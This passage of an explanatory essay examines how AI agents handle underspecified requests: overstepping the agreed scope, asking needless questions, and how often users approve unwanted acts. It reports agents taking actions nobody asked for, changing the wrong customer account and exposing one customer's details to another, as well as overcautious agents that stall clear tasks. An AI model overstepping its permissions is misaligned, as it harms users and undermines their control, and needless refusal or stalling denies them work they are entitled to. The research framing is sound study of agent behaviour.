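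Such overstepping also happens outside benchmarks. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had asked.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published rules for how each company intends its models to behave, but a model may not follow them perfectly.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example similar to the tidying robot, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI treats details and permissions differently. For details, a model should assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. If the request is still unclear, it should make a safe guess and state its assumptions, or ask. If it can act in the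 world and the user's wishes are unclear, it should try to avoid mistakes that would be hard to reverse.

OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. It covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must stop for approval. The model may not go beyond this scope without approval, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Some activities, such as hacking, acquiring resources or starting further agents, are forbidden unless an instruction explicitly authorises them.

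The scope can be short or built into a product's design. For example, someone who turns on a coding tool's option to apply changes automatically has agreed to a scope. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. The model replies with a short plan that assumes non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks whether it can start booking. The user can then correct a wrong assumption before the model books anything.

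Within the scope, OpenAI wants the model to keep side effects small and easy to undo. For example, if a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, the model should suggest showing the user the list of newsletters first and archiving the emails instead of deleting them. Here the model checks even though the user explicitly asked for deletion.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more weight to judgement. Claude, the company's model, should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect standards that users expect without stating them. It should not, on its own initiative, take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. But Anthropic also regards needless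 caution as a real drawback, and does not assume that an unhelpful answer is safe.

Both companies' models should, by default, fill in missing details with what a sensible person would expect. The defaults differ more on unrequested actions. Suppose the tidying robot is sure its owner would be happy for it to sort out a drawer as well. Under OpenAI's rule, the robot has to ask, because the drawer is outside the agreed scope. Anthropic's rule on high-stakes actions doesn't settle such a small matter, and leaves the robot to judge what the owner would want.

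With important papers, both rules should stop the robot, but Anthropic's depends on the robot correctly predicting that the owner would object. A robot that has wrongly taken months of silence as approval would predict no objection. OpenAI's rule avoids that error, because silence alone can't widen the scope. But the robot and the owner may understand the original scope differently. The robot might think "clear the desk" covers the papers when the owner doesn't.

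### What does caution cost?

One objection to cautious agents is that they would be useless if they treated every silence as a prohibition. Nobody gives explicit permission for every step of a task, and a robot that waited for it would never put the books away. Users who have to approve everything may also stop reading what they approve, a problem OpenAI mentions in the Model Spec.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests this drawback on a small scale. The researchers ran three models on 115 of their tasks, 45 ambiguous and 70 clear, with different instructions. One instruction was to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. Another was to list every intended change before making it. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks.

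| Model | Added instruction | Tasks with overstepping, out of 115 | Clear tasks completed, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 21 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ask first | 6 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | List changes | 15 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 29 | 63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Ask first | 14 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | List changes | 23 | 55 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | None | 28 | 67 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Ask first | 8 | 52 |
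| Qwen 3.5 Plus | List changes | 15 | 65 |

Asking first made overstepping much rarer but also substantially reduced the number of tasks completed. GPT-5.4 overstepped on 15 fewer tasks and completed 19 fewer. Listing changes reduced completions less, but it reliably reduced overstepping only for Qwen. The researchers picked types of task on which agents often overstep, so on more ordinary work, asking first would probably prevent less overstepping and might still interrupt just as many tasks.

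Across the whole benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro overstepped least but asked the most needless questions. It stopped to ask on 17.3% of the clear tasks and completed 81.4% of them. Gemini 3 Flash asked on only 2.6% and completed 94.2%, but it overstepped more than twice as often. UnderSpecBench shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek v4 acted most often and had the highest rates of both correct actions (36.8% of all runs) and overstepping (46.3%).

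Other comparisons suggest that agents can overstep less without completing fewer tasks. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of the office tasks, 88.1% and 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 overstepped in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. An agent that can distinguish a missing detail from a missing permission needs to ask only about the permission.

The table probably overstates the harm done by asking, because each run ended when the agent asked its question. If a user wanted a reply sent to a client and the agent asked for confirmation, the benchmark recorded a failure. A real user could have said yes, and the agent would have sent the reply a little later. That delay matters little to a user at the keyboard, but an agent working overnight might have to wait until morning for an answer.

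## When should a learner act, ask or hold back?

In the office tasks, agents instructed to ask first overstepped less but also finished less, so neither always asking nor always guessing can be the right policy. Whether the robot should act, ask or hold back depends on how likely the act is to be unwanted, how much harm it would do, how much trouble a question causes, and what the owner loses if the robot leaves the job undone.

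### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the owner doesn't want the papers thrown out. Throwing out papers the owner wanted does harm H, a question costs c in interruption, and clearing papers the owner is happy to lose is worth B. Compared with a robot that always does the right thing, this one can expect to lose

act: p × H

ask: c

hold back: (1 − p) × B

After five silent evenings, p is 11% if the owner's attentiveness is fixed, but a robot that wrongly treated the evenings as independent would put p at 1.9%. In the table, c is 2 and B is 5.

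| Harm if unwanted | Estimate of p | Act | Ask | Hold back | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1% | 11.1 | 2 | 4.4 | Ask |
| 100 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 2 | 4.9 | Act |
| 10 | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2 | 4.4 | Act |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.2 | 2 | 4.9 | Act |

When the harm is 100, the robot acts on the mistaken estimate because it expects to lose 1.9, slightly less than the 2 it would lose by asking. Its true expected loss is 11.1. When the harm is 10, the robot should act whichever estimate it uses, so the mistake does no damage. Since this owner's silence can never bring p below 11.1%, it can't justify acting without asking if the harm is more than about 18 (2 divided by 0.111).

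If the owner can't answer, the robot should hold back in the first row, since holding back would lose about 4.4 and acting would lose about 11.1. It should also hold back when the job hardly matters. If clearing the papers were worth only 1, leaving them would lose about 0.9, which is less than the trouble of asking.

One answer can also cover many evenings. Suppose the possible harm is 10 each evening and the owner's answer would settle the matter for the next ten. Acting on all ten evenings has a total expected harm of 11.1, so the robot should ask, even though it was right to act when only one evening was at stake. The robot with the mistaken estimate would put the total at 1.9 and act without asking.

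### Terms that nobody wrote down

The robot can't ask about everything its owner left out. People who write contracts have the same difficulty, because nobody can foresee every situation or afford to write a clause for each one. Economists call contracts with these gaps incomplete. They work anyway because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. A customer who hires a painter doesn't need a clause forbidding the painter to read the letters on the hall table, because both already understand that the painter shouldn't.

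A reward function or an instruction is incomplete in the same way, so a learner could fill its gaps with the norms of the people it works for. Norms help most when the teacher's silence provides no evidence. For example, almost anyone would object to a robot driving into lava, whether or not its designer had thought of lava. In the calculation, a norm changes the robot's starting probability. If people generally don't throw out one another's papers, the robot might start at 50% instead of 20%. After five silences it would still be at 33%, so it should ask even when the harm is only 10.

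A learner can't rely on norms where households differ. Some people throw away a receipt at the shop door and others keep it for seven years, so custom doesn't show which the owner of a particular desk would do. Norms are also missing when a machine can do something that no painter or cleaner could, such as reading ten years of letters in a minute to decide which ones matter, because no custom has had time to form. Sometimes the norm is to ask. A new cleaner who found loose papers on a desk would probably check before throwing them out, and few employers would find the question silly.

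### Which question to ask

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) start from a stricter rule in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They divide the features of the world into those the robot knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The robot leaves everything in the last group unchanged until the user explicitly says otherwise. Silence never counts as permission, so the papers would stay off limits no matter how many evenings the user said nothing.

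The robot then looks for the best plan that changes nothing locked or unknown. That plan may be slow, so the robot asks about unknown features, but only those that could affect which plan is best. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch as quickly as is safe. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The next two involve moving a box and opening a door, and the slowest of the four needs only the door. The building also has a third box and another door, but the best plan would never touch them, whatever the user allowed, so the robot never asks about them. It also has no reason to ask about moving a box if the user has already said the door must stay shut.

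If the robot may interrupt only once, with a question about a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the tidying robot can ask about only one feature, and that leaving everything in place is worth 4, moving a vase is worth 7, and recycling the papers is worth 10. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the vase is locked but the papers were free, so it gets 4 when the other question would have led to 10, a regret of 6. If it asks about the papers, the worst case is that they are locked but the vase was free, a regret of only 3, so it should ask about the papers.

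This method needs no probabilities, which suits a robot that can't estimate how attentive its owner is. But it can choose the less useful question. If the owner is 90% likely to allow the vase to be moved and 10% likely to give up the papers, asking about the vase gains 2.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for the papers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. It always found a question with the smallest possible regret, much faster than searching every combination. A simpler method that built up its question greedily did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets, but fell behind when there was more to choose between. In these tests, the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the user's answers were always right. The robot also had a complete list of features, and it could not have asked about a harm missing from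 that list.

Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers a robot that starts without a safe plan and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar test to coding agents. It generates programs under different possible answers to a question and checks whether the programs behave differently. If they don't, the agent doesn't need to ask.

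### Look, ask or disclose

The robot has another option, which is to read the papers before deciding. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for when an agent may act without guessing. Every request rests on claims that the user takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits that name. Under the standard, an agent may cancel it only if each such claim is

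- settled, because what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true;
- resolved, because the agent raised the doubt and the user answered it in favour of the act; or
- disclosed, because the agent has told the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone.

They build on Lewis's idea that such claims stand unless somebody objects, and treat a search result as a possible objection. If the search shows one reservation but gives a total of two matches, the agent should open the other one or ask which the user means.

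Searching helps test a claim only if the results would differ when the claim is false. Otherwise, the results have a likelihood ratio of 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's searches return the same results whether one reservation exists or two, the agent will act before asking its first question equally often in both cases. Adding to its instructions cannot make the two rates differ.

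They gave agents 16 tasks of this kind, each with an action that couldn't be undone, and varied the search results. The table compares 36 earlier agents with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest three acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
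| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Most earlier agents could report the count when the researchers asked, yet many still acted on the record in front of them. The newest models opened the second record every time. But when there was no sign of a second record, they acted as confidently as they did on a single match. The note also made them hold back almost as much when only one reservation existed as when there was more than one.

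Agents did better when a user stated an assumption they could check against the record they were about to change. In another set of tasks, a user asked the agent to delete a folder whose record showed that it held one item. Earlier agents that normally deleted empty folders deleted this one 67% of the time when the user said nothing about its contents, and 28% of the time when the user had said it was empty. The 67% isn't an error rate, because deleting a folder with an item in it may be fine if the user never said it was empty.

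The danger was clearest in a simulated shop, where the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned only that customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Returning both accounts reduced the errors but led agents to reveal one customer's details to the other. The best search returned neither account until the user gave a matching street address. With users who knew their street, agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% without the second customer, and never changed the wrong account.

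Questions failed when the user's answers didn't distinguish between the accounts. The two newest models changed 14 accounts after raising a doubt with the user. Ten of those changes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that fitted only one.

Disclosure, the third way of meeting the standard, seems well suited to the tidying robot if the owner usually reads its messages. The robot could put the papers in a box by the door, tell the owner, and recycle them on Friday unless the owner objects. But it would then have to interpret silence again, since the owner may not have read the message. If the owner reads 95% of such messages and always rescues papers they want, the expected harm falls from 11.1 to about 0.6. If the owner reads only half of them, it is still 5.6, and a direct question would be better. Agents also don't reliably disclose. When the researchers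 gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo the act, the cautious ones acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases.

Zhao and colleagues require the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second match is, which can be too strict. If one name in a thousand has a second match and a mistake does harm of 100, the expected harm from acting is 0.1, less than the harm of 2 from asking. But the agent has to know that the figure is one in a thousand. The tidying robot was just as sure of its 1.9% estimate, and a rule that ignores such estimates would have stopped it.

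### How often do agents ask?

Until recently, coding agents hardly ever asked questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real reports of software faults and had a language model shorten them, leaving out details a programmer would need. A second model played the user and could supply those details on request. When agents had to ask, they fixed up to 74% more faults than from the short reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, fixing 89% as many as it did with the full reports.

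The models almost never asked unless prompted to. The researchers then gave them a random mixture of full and shortened reports, with either a neutral reminder that they could ask or a strong statement that asking was critical. "Missed" is the share of shortened reports on which the model didn't ask, and "needless" is the share of full reports on which it asked.

| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
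|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of report apart without asking more needless questions. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. When Qwen had to ask, it asked six questions on average, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, and the results were similar. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. These models are now old, and the shortened reports were vaguer than most reports people write.

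Many gaps appear only after work has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, designed tasks with three to five missing or contradictory details that agents would run into as they worked. On database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time with all the details and 39% when it had to decide what to ask. An agent that missed even one gap failed the whole task. Claude uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it couldn't. A robot that asks all its questions before it starts would miss most gaps of this kind. Training a smaller model to ask more relevant questions also helped it complete more tasks.

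Newer models do better when told to clarify first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine models question a simulated client and then build software with no further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted, but only 67% of its finished projects passed every check. Some of the failures were presumably programming errors, which more questions to the client would not have prevented.

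### What is a yes worth?

The calculation assumed that the owner answers correctly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and a second group did so only for actions that a model had flagged. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

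| Who decided | Questions per person | Extra actions approved when asked | Extra actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

People with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. The assistant then asked about 199 of the extra actions, and people approved 133 of them. Selection may explain part of the high approval rate, since anyone who had chosen "never" for private information got no questions about it. But selection can't explain why more of the extra actions went ahead overall, and Yan's study doesn't establish the reason. The study put no real money or messages at stake, and people may be more careful when their own are at risk.

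An action outside the task isn't necessarily unwanted, because someone may be glad of the travel insurance. The answers participants gave before the day began are a closer measure of what they wanted. Their rules later sent them 56 requests for extra actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 (43%). Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may have clicked "allow" out of habit.

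A yes from such a person is only modest evidence of what they want. In the group that decided everything, people approved 94% of the actions their tasks required. If an owner approves 43% of unwanted acts and 94% of acceptable ones, a yes has a likelihood ratio of about 0.46 and lowers a 20% suspicion that an act is unwanted to about 10%, whereas one silence lowered it to 13%. Further approvals, like repeated silences, add little if the owner gives them by habit.

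Even so, a yes, unlike silence, shows that the question reached the owner and gives permission, whether or not the owner thought hard about it. A robot that recycles the papers after a yes hasn't overstepped, although it may still have done harm. If owners approve 43% of unwanted acts, asking in the first row of the cost table loses 2 for the interruption and 4.8 for mistaken approvals, or 6.8 in all. That is still better than acting without asking, but worse than leaving the papers alone.

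A yes also covers only what the question described. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tires of prompts and permanently allows an agent to search files. The user means the sales folder, but the agent can now search the whole home directory without asking. Their alternative offers narrower permissions, such as searching within one folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond them. In a study, 16 people granted these narrower permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones under the usual system.

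Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, do something similar when plans change. Suppose a user has approved flights for two passengers with a limit of $100 each, then moves one passenger to a day when the fare is $120. Their system keeps the approval for the other passenger and asks only whether the user will pay the extra $20.
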